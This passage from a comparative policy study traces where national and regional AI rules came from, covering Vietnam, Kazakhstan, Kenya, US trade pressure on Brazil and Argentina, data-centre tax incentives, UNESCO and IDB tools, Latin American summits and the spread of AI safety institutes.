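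Vietnam's AI law follows South Korea's definition of AI, although most commentators see the EU as the law's source. IAPP's *Vietnam's first standalone AI law* calls it a clear example of the Brussels effect. The Korean law, in CSET's translation, defines AI as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities, and lists learning, reasoning, perception, judgment and understanding of language. Nong's *Novel provisions in the Law on Artificial Intelligence* gives Vietnam's definition as the electronic replication of the same five abilities, in the same order. The EU instead defines AI as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs.

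Translation is unlikely to put five items in the same order, though it can make two texts look more alike than they are. Similar wording appears in an older Korean law on information technology, so Korea probably used the phrase before Vietnam did. Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam's first AI Law to take effect from March 2026* also says that the law's approach to risk drew on the experience of the EU and South Korea.

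That experience was mostly in drafting laws. South Korea's law was not yet in force when Vietnam voted, and three weeks before the vote the European Commission had proposed delaying the EU's rules for high-risk AI. Emulation therefore explains Vietnam's law better than learning does and, at least for the early draft, better than competition. In *AI ambitions test Vietnam's balance between innovation, state control*, Yoo and Dinh (2025) report that the October draft required every foreign AI provider to have a local legal representative, and that experts warned its rules and penalties could discourage investors. South Korea requires a representative only from larger foreign companies, such as those with a million daily Korean users.

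The evidence for Chinese influence is weaker. Vietnam's AI law prohibits fake content that could seriously endanger national security or public order, and Chinese rules on generative AI also protect security and order. But Vietnam's 2018 cybersecurity law already contained such language, so the drafters didn't need a Chinese text. Vietnam and China both require labels on some AI-generated content, but so do the EU and South Korea. Vietnam's AI law has no distinctively Russian provision that would suggest Russian influence.

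Vietnam changed the European model mainly by giving officials more discretion. Its law sets out principles and leaves much of the detail to decrees and ministries, according to Conventus Law. MediaLaws' *Does Vietnam's AI Law signal a new model of AI governance* argues that this wide discretion makes the system different from Europe's even where the structure is the same. A company in Hanoi may know that its AI system is high-risk but still have to wait for a ministry to specify the requirements. The law also creates a national fund for AI development, according to JURIST's *Vietnam implements sweeping AI law* (2026).

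Vietnam's AI law gives most existing systems until March 2027 to comply, and those in health, education and finance until September 2027, according to Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam artificial intelligence law* (2026). Like the EU and South Korea, Vietnam passed a general AI law and then postponed its hardest parts.

### Kazakhstan's European bans and Russian definition

President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev signed Kazakhstan's AI law on 17 November 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Kazakhstan has a powerful president and a civil law system with Soviet roots. Members of the lower house of parliament led the drafting, and Tokayev created a ministry for AI and digital development two months before he signed the law.

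The bans in Kazakhstan's AI law closely resemble the EU's. They cover systems that manipulate people subliminally, exploit their vulnerabilities or score them on their social behaviour. The law also has three levels of risk. This combination is unlikely to be a coincidence, particularly because Kazakhstan has little history of debate about social scoring. The EU offered no trade reward for adopting the bans, so Kazakhstan more likely copied them because of the EU's reputation than because of pressure.

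The definition of AI in Kazakhstan's law came from Russia. Russia's 2019 AI strategy describes AI as technology that imitates human cognitive functions and achieves results at least comparable to those of human intellectual activity. Kazakhstan's law likewise refers to the ability to imitate human cognitive functions, with results comparable to or better than those of human intellectual activity. Kazakh legislators work in Russian as well as Kazakh, so they can easily consult Russian legal texts. An assembly of parliamentarians from former Soviet republics had also adopted a model AI law in April 2025, and the wording may have reached Kazakhstan through it. Either way, Russia influenced the law's wording more than its policy, because Russia had no general AI law to copy.

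Kazakhstan's duty to label AI-generated material could have come from the EU or China, because both have one. Kazakhstan mainly altered the bans. The EU prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces and schools because employees and pupils can't easily refuse it. The Kazakh law generally allows it if the person consents, even though an employee may find it hard to refuse an employer. The law also provides for a state-run platform for developing AI, but it has no compute threshold or special duties for frontier models.

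### The African Union and Kenya

Ministers of the African Union endorsed a non-binding Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. It recommends that governments adopt national strategies, invest in data and skills, and review existing laws before writing new ones. UNESCO supported the drafting and strongly influenced the ethical principles, and the strategy also builds on the Union's earlier data policy framework. More than 130 ministers and experts discussed the draft in June 2024. The Union developed the strategy with outside advisers and did not model it on any single foreign statute.

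The African Union's strategy differs considerably in emphasis from the EU's AI Act, which starts from the harm a product might do to people in a market that already has plenty of AI. The African strategy puts as much emphasis on the harm of being left out, for example because models work badly in African languages or because foreign companies control the data. It puts less emphasis on severe accidents with frontier models. Most African governments' own strategies resemble it.

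Kenya launched its national AI strategy in March 2025, after publishing a draft for comment in January. Germany's development agency, GIZ, supported the work. This kind of support doesn't fit neatly into the four explanations. Germany attached no known threat or reward to a particular rule, but a donor that pays for workshops and advisers can influence which foreign examples officials discuss. The strategy's priorities are infrastructure, data and research, and governance is one of several supporting themes. It gives more weight to local languages and control over data than a European text would.

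Kenya's AI strategy isn't legally binding, so the country's binding rules on AI come mostly from older laws. The most important is the Data Protection Act of 2019, which follows the GDPR closely and limits fully automated decisions. In May 2025 the High Court ordered Worldcoin, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, to delete the iris and face scans it had collected from Kenyans, partly because it had not properly assessed the risks beforehand. The case was about biometric data rather than an AI model, but it shows that Kenyan judges will enforce a rule of European origin against a foreign technology company, as Brazil's regulator did with Meta.

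### Countries that build models and countries that import them

The table sets out where each text came from and how its drafters changed it.

| Text | Main source | Channel | Best evidence | Main alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | EU; California for frontier duties | A ministry seeking authority, and civil society groups | Park's drafting history; the 10^26 threshold | Protects business customers more than the people affected |
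| Japan | Its own voluntary guidelines | Government study group and ruling party | Earlier proposals | Dropped the proposed frontier duties |
| Vietnam | EU and South Korea | Science ministry | Matching definition of AI | Leaves more to officials |
| Kazakhstan | EU for bans, Russia for the definition | Legislators who read Russian texts | Similar wording | Consent can lift a ban |
| African Union | UNESCO and its own data policy | Regional organisation | Shared principles | Adds the risk of exclusion |
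| Kenya | International principles; GDPR in older law | Foreign aid and advisers | GIZ's role | Leaves enforcement to existing law |

South Korea and Japan have companies that build large models, while Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Kenya mostly rely on foreign models. Kazakhstan is a partial exception because it has a state-backed language model, though its researchers built it on Meta's Llama.

Having domestic AI developers seems to lead countries to set lighter penalties. Park considers the survival of the Korean platforms Naver and Kakao critical to Seoul's ability to depart from the European approach, which civil society groups strongly preferred. In September 2026 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, rejected calls to slow AI development, saying that slowing down means something very different for a leading country than for one trying to catch up, according to Park Jong-jin (2026), in *배경훈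 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지*. A government that thinks this way has a reason to keep compliance costs low for local companies.

Vietnam and Kazakhstan wrote stricter rules on uses of AI but not on frontier models, even though countries that import their models have fewer developers to protect. This may be partly because they lack expertise. Almada points out that many countries don't have the technical and legal specialists to apply the EU's rules on general-purpose models, even if they would like to copy them. Importing countries also have less leverage, since a developer would lose less revenue by withholding a model from a small market than from a large one. But South Korea and Japan are much richer than the other three countries, which could explain why they have more expertise as well as more developers.

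South Korea's frontier rule is broadly consistent with this pattern, because it bound only foreign companies when it took effect. The Brazilian Senate's proposed duties on general-purpose models would also fall mostly on foreign companies. Enforcing the Korean rule will be harder once a Korean company trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, because the ministry will have to enforce it against a company it is trying to promote. The government could instead raise the threshold by decree, without a vote in parliament.

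## Trade pressure and rivalry for investment

A country that imports its AI models must consider how the exporting country will react to its rules. The United States can threaten tariffs or withhold chips, and its companies can build their data centres elsewhere. Trade records are useful evidence of this pressure because they contain demands, dates and signed promises.

The United States clearly coerced Canada into agreeing to scrap its digital services tax, a tax on large internet companies' local revenue. Trump broke off trade talks over the tax on 27 June 2025, and two days later Canada announced that it would scrap it. The demand was specific and the threat was public. The evidence of coercion over AI rules is much less clear.

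### The American tariff on Brazil

On 9 July 2025 Trump threatened Brazil with 50 percent tariffs. *Comments to the U.S. Trade Representative on USTR 2025 0043*, by the American consumer group Public Citizen, lists the three reasons he gave: a supposed trade deficit, the trial of former president Jair Bolsonaro over an alleged coup plot, and Supreme Court rulings that made platforms liable for illegal posts. Six days later the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to foreign practices that the United States considers unreasonable and harmful to its commerce.

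The notice, USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025), covers six subjects, including ethanol and deforestation. Its digital complaints concern the platform ruling, secret court orders to remove posts and accounts, limits on sending personal data abroad, and the government's favourable treatment of its own payment system. It doesn't mention AI. It states that the United States has an overall trade surplus with Brazil, which weakens Trump's first reason.

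On 1 June 2026, USTR (2026) found against Brazil on all six subjects. Its summary of the digital findings covers the court orders, the penalties for disobeying them and the payment system, but omits data transfers and the general ruling on liability. USTR proposed a 25 percent tariff (Crowell & Moring, *USTR Finds Certain Brazilian Practices in Six Issue Areas Actionable*, 2026), which took effect on 22 July with exemptions for many farm, aircraft and energy products (Greenberg Traurig, *USTR Announces Section 301 Tariffs on Brazil*, 2026).

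Brazil's AI bill stalled in the same weeks, but an unfinished text and an election are enough to explain the delay. Eight days after the findings, Hugo Motta ruled out a vote. In the month the tariff began, Congress postponed the bill until after the election. The Americans had made no public demand about the bill, and Motta's reasons were all domestic. The change that platforms wanted most, removing their recommendation systems from the high-risk list, came in December 2024, before Trump returned to office. Some deputies may have preferred not to annoy Washington further during the negotiations, though public records would probably not show it.

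Brazil doesn't seem to have given way on the practices that the United States did name. When USTR (2026) imposed the tariff, its head, Jamieson Greer, said that a year of extensive negotiations had "not resolved these issues." Greer had good reason to publicize any concession.

### Did pressure strengthen Brazil's rules?

Foreign pressure can also backfire by making regulation seem patriotic. Supporters of "digital sovereignty", the idea that a country should control its own data, platforms and infrastructure, can present a strict law as resistance to foreign bullying. The Snowden leaks in 2013 helped supporters of Brazil's internet law, the Marco Civil, make this case.

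Some events in 2025 fit this argument. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's approval rose in the weeks after the tariff threat, although food prices were also falling. On 17 September, two months into the American investigation, Lula signed a law requiring online platforms to protect children and sent Congress a bill on competition in digital markets.

The children's law also had other causes. The Senate had passed a version in 2024, and the Chamber took it up in August 2025 after the influencer Felca published a video about the sexual exploitation of children online, which tens of millions of people watched. The AI bill is a better test because it had no comparable scandal behind it, and it didn't speed up. Rousseff signed the Marco Civil about seven months after declaring it urgent, whereas the AI bill was still in the Chamber 17 months after the American investigation began.

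The pressure therefore seems to have made Brazil less willing to abandon its existing rules, but does not seem to have helped it pass new ones on AI. This may be because the American complaint was about speech and payments. Brazilians who wanted to defend their sovereignty could rally around the Supreme Court or Pix, the popular payment system, and had no particular reason to think about tests for AI models.

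### What the new trade agreements forbid

The United States has also written digital rules into "agreements on reciprocal trade", in which governments make concessions in return for lower American tariffs. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Impact of Reciprocal Trade Agreements Examined in Annual Trade Barrier Report* (2026) lists nine signatories by spring 2026: Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia and Taiwan. An agreement binds a country only after both sides complete their legal procedures. Even *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions* (2026), from CCIA, a technology industry association that welcomes the digital rules, says they could expand American companies' access "if operationalized."

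The table sets out the clauses most relevant to AI in two of the texts, the United States–Argentina Agreement on Reciprocal Trade and Investment (2026) and the White House's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025). Neither agreement mentions AI in its main articles.

| Clause | Operative words | What it would forbid or require |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina, 2.2 | "without additional conformity assessment requirements" | Forbids a second Argentine check on American goods that already meet US or international standards |
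| Argentina, 3.2(1) | "refraining from measures that discriminate against U.S. digital services" | Forbids treating American digital services worse than others |
| Argentina, 3.2(2) | "source code, or other proprietary knowledge" | Forbids making American companies hand these over as a condition of doing business |
| Malaysia, 3.3 | "shall consult with the United States" | Requires talks before Malaysia signs a digital trade deal that threatens essential US interests |
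| Malaysia, 5.2 | "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" | Requires Malaysia to follow American limits on sensitive technology, including chips |

None of this stops Argentina from requiring AI developers to publish a safety plan or report incidents, provided the duty applies to everyone. Requiring tests before release is harder, because the ban in Article 3.2(2) also covers making a company "provide access to a particular technology", and a developer could argue that this includes letting officials test an unreleased model. The article's exception for regulators covers source code and algorithms needed for a specific investigation or inspection, but it doesn't mention model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which testers sometimes need. An Argentine testing law would be safer if it let officials test through an ordinary user connection and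 opened a formal inspection for anything more.

The ban on discrimination is vague about rules such as a threshold of 10^26 training operations, which applies to every country's companies but might in practice affect mostly American ones. The article on digital services taxes forbids discrimination "in law or in fact", while the article on digital services uses only the word "discriminate", so a government could argue that a neutral threshold is allowed. *Comparing the Digital Trade Provisions in the New U.S. Trade Deals* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2026) also describes the word's meaning as unclear. It says that only Malaysia obtained a footnote confirming its right to regulate in the public interest, but that the footnote probably makes little difference.

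The clearest limit concerns AI built into products. Under an annex, Argentina must accept US Food and Drug Administration approval as sufficient evidence that an American-made medical device meets Argentine requirements. Argentina therefore couldn't demand a separate European-style assessment before allowing the sale of an American scanner that uses AI to detect tumours. A chatbot sold over the internet is probably a service, so Article 2.2, which covers goods, wouldn't protect it in the same way.

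Argentina also promises to recognise the United States as having adequate data protection. The EU's current arrangement with the United States covers only American companies that certify their compliance, and the EU may object if Europeans' data can pass through Argentina to companies that haven't. The promise could therefore endanger the EU's recognition of Argentina's own data protection as adequate, which dates from 2003.

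### Whether the agreements changed any AI rules

Argentina had no general AI law to drop, and Milei's government was already promising light regulation in 2024. The agreement, signed on 5 February 2026, can't have caused that choice, but it could make it last longer. A later government that wanted compulsory testing would have to interpret the clauses narrowly, risk new tariffs or give six months' notice of leaving. Greer called the partnership a model for the Americas, according to USTR's *Ambassador Greer Signs the United States–Argentina Agreement on Reciprocal Trade and Investment* (2026), so other governments in the region can expect similar requests.

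Malaysia's trade minister, Tengku Zafrul, told reporters on the day of signing that the duty to consult did not require American approval. "It is just consultation," he said (Malay Mail, 2025). He was right about Article 3.3, but another clause lets the United States end the agreement and restore its earlier tariff if Malaysia signs a preferential trade deal that threatens essential American interests. That threat weakened in February 2026, when the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that the clause refers to. The tariff on Brazil shows that the United States has other legal ways to impose tariffs.

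Digital services taxes are a useful comparison because the United States asked for something specific. Global Trade Alert, which tracks trade policy, found commitments not to impose such taxes in seven agreements and attributes them to American pressure. The nearly identical wording of the commitments supports this. But none of the governments that made them is among the eight that the United States listed in 2026 as having such a tax, so most gave up the option of introducing one rather than existing revenue. If the United States asked for similar promises on AI testing, countries with no testing law would probably find them just as easy to make and would regret them only later.

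The US government's official complaints about AI have so far been more about markets than safety. *Trump's Updated "Special Book"* (St. Louis, 2026) reports that the 2026 edition of USTR's yearly list of foreign trade barriers includes the EU's AI Act and AI policies in five other jurisdictions, largely because they favour local industry. Examples include Japan's subsidies for domestic AI and purchasing rules in South Korea and Ecuador. St. Louis works for Public Citizen and strongly opposes the list, but complaints about safety rules would be more useful to someone campaigning for those rules. *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* (Asia Business Daily) adds that South Korea's science ministry had limited bids for AI chips and cloud services to Korean companies.

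While negotiating with Washington, South Korea softened its AI law by postponing most fines for at least a year. It also had a domestic reason to do so, since most Korean startups felt unready to comply. Vietnam announced the framework of a trade deal with the United States in October 2025 and passed its AI law six weeks later, so the negotiations didn't stop it from regulating.

### Trump's statement in Shenzhen

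On 19 November 2026 Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed regulation that would "control and stifle" AI, adding that "we won't allow that to happen, frankly." Reports differ on an important word. Bloomberg's account, in Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), says he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) and Коммерсантъ's *Трамп пообещал заблокировать любое «глобалистское регулирование» ИИ* (2026), a Russian report citing CBS News, have "globalist" instead of "robust".

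"Robust regulation" would include a strict national law in Peru or Vietnam, while "globalist regulation" suggests international rules. More reports support the second version, which also fits Trump's earlier objections to international governance of AI. Both versions show what Washington wants without naming a country, law or penalty. The statement came after Peru's decree and the Korean and Vietnamese laws, so it can't have caused the omissions in those texts. It could still discourage new bills in APEC members such as Chile, though not directly in Brazil or Argentina, which aren't members.

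### Access to chips and models

A few days before the summit, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on licences for advanced AI chips that covers data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Business Standard reports that the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips remotely. It has no stated connection to the five countries' AI laws, but it lets Washington influence how fast their data centres can grow, and a government that depends on licences may hesitate to oppose Washington on other issues.

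Malaysia got little visible protection from its promise to follow American export controls. The agreement provides only that the United States "may" take cooperation into account when applying those controls. Argentina's promise is weaker, since it must coordinate its controls with Washington's "when appropriate", but the reward is equally uncertain. Coercion works best when the weaker side knows how to avoid the penalty or earn the reward, and neither country knows this.

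Companies also have some leverage. When Brazil's data protection authority stopped Meta from training AI on Brazilians' posts in July 2024, Meta switched off its generative AI tools in Brazil. About two months later, the authority let the training resume after Meta agreed to tell users about it and make it easier to opt out. The authority narrowed its ban and Meta changed its practices, so the outcome looks like a compromise. The authority's pressure worked partly because Brazil is one of Meta's largest markets, whereas a developer could leave Honduras or Paraguay at much less cost.

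Open models, which anyone can download, reduce this dependence, though they still need chips to run on. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, cites an estimate that open models trail private ones by five to twelve months. A bank or a ministry may be able to tolerate that lag. But open models make safety rules harder to enforce, because a government has no supplier to threaten with exclusion once people have copied the model.

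### Tax breaks for data centres

On the September day that President Lula signed Brazil's law protecting children online, he also created Redata, a special tax regime for data centres. It suspended federal taxes on servers and other equipment, including import duties on products that Brazil doesn't make. In return, companies had to reserve at least 10 percent of their capacity for the Brazilian market, invest 2 percent of the value of their purchases in local research, and use clean energy. Lula issued it as a provisional measure, which lapses unless Congress approves it in time.

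Argentina offers a broader deal. Its incentive regime for large investments, which Congress approved in June 2024, cuts corporate income tax from 35 to 25 percent for projects worth at least $200 million and guarantees stable tax, customs and currency rules for 30 years. In October 2025 OpenAI and the energy company Sur Energy signed a non-binding letter of intent for a data centre in Patagonia that could cost up to $25 billion. Chile's national plan for data centres, from December 2024, relies more on faster permits and help with choosing sites.

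These policies look like competition between economic equals, as Simmons and colleagues would expect. All three countries have plenty of renewable energy and want the same customers. But there is little sign that any of them weakened an AI safety rule to win a data centre. Argentina had no AI law to weaken. The Brazilian Senate had softened its AI bill nine months before Redata, and its rapporteur had rejected a proposal for duty-free data centre zones. Chile's government left prior approval out of its AI bill seven months before it published its data centre plan.

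One reason may be that AI rules have little effect on where companies put their servers. Most rules on AI applications depend on where people use a system. Brazil's rules on hiring software would hardly affect a data centre in the Brazilian state of Ceará that serves customers in Texas, but a bank in São Paulo would have to follow them even if its model ran in Virginia. Compliance also costs little compared with taxes. Hypothetically, if taxes add 20 percent to the price of $1 billion worth of servers, suspending those taxes saves $200 million, while an impact assessment might cost a few hundred thousand dollars. An investor would care far more about the tax, the electricity price and the grid connection than about AI rules.

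Rules on training are an exception, because companies can choose where to train. Brazil's proposal to make developers pay copyright holders could lead them to train elsewhere, and so could a safety duty that applied only to models trained in the country. A government worried about investment could avoid the second problem by applying its frontier safety rules to any model offered in the country, wherever the developer trained it.

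Competition for data centres can even lead to stricter conditions. Residents of Cerrillos, near Santiago, opposed a Google data centre because of the water it would use. After an environmental court partly reversed its permit in 2024, Google said it would restart the process with an air-cooled design. Chile remained attractive enough to ask for stricter conditions, though these concerned water use rather than AI.

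### China's technology and training

China mostly offers poorer governments credit, equipment, training and models they can download. At a meeting with Latin American and Caribbean governments in Beijing in May 2025, Xi Jinping promised a credit line of 66 billion yuan (about $9 billion), 3,500 scholarships and 10,000 training places over three years. Only part of this concerns technology. China didn't publicly ask for an AI law in return, and none of the Latin American bills seems to contain a distinctively Chinese rule.

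Training could affect policy more slowly, as American-trained economists influenced privatization. There is some evidence of closer professional ties. In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) analysed almost two million AI papers published from 1990 to 2021. They compared the number of joint papers and citations between each pair of countries with the number expected from the countries' overall output. By this measure, Brazil's ties with China grew stronger between 2000 and 2021.

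The United States still had the wider network in 2017–2021, with unusually strong research ties to 46 countries, compared with China's 17. These ties are measured against expected levels, which partly corrects for the rapid overall growth of Chinese science. However, the data end before ChatGPT's release, and researchers who write papers together don't necessarily agree on regulation.

The United States is using trade agreements to try to limit China's offers. Argentina, for instance, commits to using only communications equipment suppliers that don't compromise security, wording probably meant to exclude Huawei. So far, the rivalry seems to affect what equipment governments may buy more than what they require of AI developers.

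### Do ambiguous states gain influence?

Some scholars think middle-ranking countries, which Tran calls "technological swing states", can benefit from this rivalry by not committing to either side. They argue that the United States and China can't easily check each other's systems or promises because it is hard to see inside an AI model, so both may need certificates, audits and standards from a third country they trust. An uncommitted country can supply these and demand something in return.

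Tran describes three ways of doing so. South Korea delays and hedges. After the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, South Korea obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories. Singapore cooperates with different powers on different subjects and has built a reputation for reliable certification. India proposes ideas that many countries can accept, such as "AI for development", which it promoted as host of the G20 summit in 2023.

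South Korea's waivers are the best evidence, since they gave it a specific benefit that a less important chip producer probably would not have received. But they depended on American goodwill, and by mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might withdraw them. Tran also counts South Korea's place in the top tier of a US chip export plan as protection, but the administration cancelled that plan in May 2025, before it took effect. The new licence rule covers both Singapore, the most trusted certifier of the three, and Malaysia, which had promised to follow every American export control, so neither ambiguity nor alignment secured an exemption.

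Gallo and colleagues found that South Korea, Singapore and India had all moved towards China and away from the United States in their research ties, while France, Canada and Japan had moved closer to both. The research ties therefore don't show the first three countries balanced between the powers, either. Tran says that the study doesn't assume the countries acted deliberately or that a central position automatically brings influence.

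That caution matters for Latin America, which Tran doesn't study. Brazil has a large market, clean electricity and ties to both powers, but it doesn't make advanced chips that they need, and it has no body that either power trusts to test frontier models. Its AI bill was delayed for ordinary domestic reasons, though leaving it unfinished could look like hedging because it keeps every option open. To gain the kind of influence Tran describes, Brazil would need to build something the powers can't easily do without, such as a respected testing laboratory, which would take longer than passing the bill.

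## International bodies, safety institutes and advocacy groups

Officials who write AI rules also learn about foreign ideas in person, at summits, workshops and training courses. UN agencies, development banks, state testing bodies and charities arrange many of these events. These organizations have influence mainly when they give busy officials something ready to use, such as a questionnaire, a list of principles or a design for a new institute, because most of them can't threaten a government with tariffs or offer it a market. In Latin America, this material covers rights, bias, skills and disinformation in some detail but hardly mentions frontier safety.

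### Ready-made tools

UNESCO offers governments two tools for applying its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. The Readiness Assessment Methodology examines a country's laws, institutions and skills, and the Ethical Impact Assessment examines a particular AI project. Chile's AI bill followed a readiness assessment, and other countries may also legislate after theirs. Globethics' *A Fair, Sovereign and Inclusive AI Governance* (2026), a position paper from Latin American civil society groups and universities, lists 14 countries and territories in the region that have completed a readiness assessment. Eight of them have published their reports since April 2025.

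A common questionnaire makes countries easier to compare. It may also make their policies more alike, because officials who receive a list of gaps will probably work through it. UNESCO wrote its recommendation before ChatGPT existed. The text covers safety in general and says AI shouldn't make life-and-death decisions, but it sets no special duties for the most capable models.

The OECD's principles come a little closer to frontier safety because they include the ability of people to override, repair or shut down an AI system that risks causing undue harm. Since February 2025 the OECD has also collected voluntary reports from developers of advanced AI on how they manage risks, under a code of conduct that the G7 agreed in 2023. But hardly any Latin American company would have reason to file a report, so a ministry in Lima could follow the OECD's advice without reading any of these reports.

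The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) offers more practical help. Levy Yeyati (2025), in *An Enabling Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a technical note for the bank, compares five foreign approaches and says the bank could train regulators and judges and supply templates for AI registers, purchasing contracts, evaluation protocols and risk assessments. The note suggests governments start with registers, contract clauses and basic incident reporting, and leave certification, audits and specialised evaluation units until later. That order seems sensible, since the region scored only 9 percent on an index of how well governments monitor their digital services, compared with 44 percent for the OECD.

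Levy Yeyati's note for the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) mentions "systemic risks" and the loss of human oversight in a single list of concerns. It describes Britain's safety institute as one feature of an innovation-friendly model but gives no advice on how to set one up. The IDB lends to most governments in Latin America and the Caribbean, so they may take its suggestions more seriously than UNESCO's. However, the note sets no loan conditions and presents its author's views, not the bank's.

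### What the regional summits passed on

The wording of the *Declaración de Santiago* (2023), from the first ministerial summit on AI ethics in Latin America and the Caribbean, is unusually easy to trace because its footnotes cite the sources. Of the eight notes, four cite UN resolutions or reports, two cite UNESCO's recommendation and two cite a statement that AI researchers from the region issued in Montevideo that March. The list of principles comes from UNESCO. The declaration also adopts the researchers' argument that the region's people should be more than producers of raw data and cheap annotation. The governments promised to take UNESCO's principles and both of its tools into account, and thanked UNESCO and the regional development bank CAF for technical and financial support.

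In March 2024, the EU held a dialogue on AI with the region in Montevideo. D4D Hub's *EU-LAC Digital Alliance Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) advertised it as covering safety, security and fundamental rights. In June, legislators from across the region met in Buenos Aires at a summit that a UN department helped to organise, according to their declaration (IGF, 2024). Seventeen governments attended a ministerial summit in Cartagena in August, according to the declaration from Colombia's technology ministry (MinTIC, 2024).

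MinTIC's agenda for the Cartagena summit, *Cumbre Ministerial Latinoamericana y del Caribe por la Inteligencia Artificial*, scheduled the chair of the OECD's working group on AI governance to speak for the last fifteen minutes before ministers adopted the declaration. This timing is weak evidence that the OECD steered the result, since officials had presumably negotiated the text beforehand and the talk's title described variety in how countries apply the OECD's principles as "healthy".

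The next summit on AI ethics took place in Montevideo that October. CAF's *Second Ministerial Summit on Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the summit's aim as promoting policies aligned with UNESCO's recommendation. In the *Declaration of Montevideo* (2024), ministers thanked UNESCO and CAF for offering to keep supporting the regional working group as its technical secretariat. A secretariat has no vote, but it can influence what ministers discuss by preparing their papers.

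Ministers also approved a *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean* (2024), which lists eleven planned products, including a method for designing AI regulation, a study of racism in public security and a study of demand for computing power. The roadmap discusses generative AI and the energy that large models use, but none of the products concerns severe harm from advanced models.

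More than 20 countries met again in Santo Domingo in June 2026. The new roadmap keeps the same five headings, according to the entry for the *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026) in the OECD's online library of AI policies. The listed outputs include a regional group of disinformation specialists, a guide to responding quickly to disinformation and an online course on gender and AI. Again, none concerns frontier models, although those models had become far more capable since 2024.

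The Montevideo declaration promised a summit every year, but the next one came twenty months later. Gisselle Burbano, who leads UNESCO's work on AI ethics in the region, told SciDev.Net (*Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap*, 2026) that what matters most is how many countries turn the commitments into policy. Chile's bill, which isn't yet law, is still the clearest example.

Governments in the region had already heard of frontier risk when they began this process. The week after the Santiago summit, Brazil and Chile joined the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the EU warned of possible catastrophic harm from the most capable models. The two governments thus signed two statements with different priorities within days. The risks a declaration mentions may depend more on the meeting's organiser and the draft it brings than on any settled national view.

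### How the safety institute spread

Other countries found it easier to copy the name of Britain's AI Safety Institute than its practice. By the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States, Singapore, Canada, Japan, France, the EU and South Korea had similar bodies. According to CEBRI's *An AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil*, all eight, including Britain's, were run by governments, concentrated on advanced AI, relied on technical specialists and had no power to regulate. The American government announced its institute during the Bletchley summit, before the British one had results to show. The timing looks more like emulation, or shared alarm about new models, than learning from Britain's experience.

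The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched an international network of AI safety institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Germany and Italy had signed the founding statement, but that September the American government announced that Kenya, rather than either of them, would be the last initial member, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*. Kenya had no testing body like Britain's, so a Latin American government might also be able to join without first building a laboratory, if the members wanted it to.

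At the network's first meeting, in San Francisco that November, the American aid agency USAID allocated $3.8 million for AI safety in partner countries, according to the trade association SIIA. The Trump administration closed the agency the following July, which ended one of the few public sources of money for such work in poorer countries.

Several of these bodies have since dropped the word "safety".

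| Body | First name | Later name | Date of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute | February 2025 |
| American institute | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | June 2025 |
| International network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | December 2025 |
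| American consortium | AI Safety Institute Consortium | NIST AI Consortium | May 2026 |

The new names partly reflect new purposes. The American consortium, which brings companies and researchers together to work with the standards agency NIST, now also promotes American AI technology, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). Britain took over coordinating the network when the name changed. In its press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the British government emphasized measurement and public trust as a route to adoption.

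The network still studies how to test advanced models. It met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance, written for independent evaluators, explains how to define a test's purpose, bring out a model's full abilities and make results comparable. France's institute separately advised evaluators with little money to first identify the decision a test will inform, then start with light tests that show whether deeper ones are worthwhile. Even a regulator with only a few engineers could follow that advice.

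### Latin America's missing institute

The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a survey by a Brazilian researcher who has worked at the Oxford Internet Institute, reports that no Latin American government belongs to the network or runs an operating safety institute. The survey says that Brazil announced an institute at the Paris summit, to focus on environmental uses of AI, but hasn't opened it. It also criticizes Brazil's AI bill for not creating an institute with its own budget.

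ITS Rio, a research institute that Ronaldo Lemos co-founded, produced the most detailed design for a Brazilian institute, with support from the foreign policy institute CEBRI. Its proposed "AI Safety and Opportunities Institute" would advise the government and industry, adapt existing test methods and connect Brazilian research centres with foreign institutes. It would leave standards to the national metrology institute and personal data to the data protection authority, the ANPD. The name reflects ITS Rio's view that the first institutes drew too much attention to existential threats and too little to the benefits of AI.

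The proposal also differs from the British model in who would control the institute. Governments run all the existing institutes, but neither the state nor companies alone would control the Brazilian one. This might protect it from a hostile president or a dominant company, but it might also give the institute less authority when it asks a developer for access to an unreleased model. Microsoft paid for part of the report and would probably prefer an advisory institute to a regulator, though the first institutes were advisory too.

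### Attempts to include more countries

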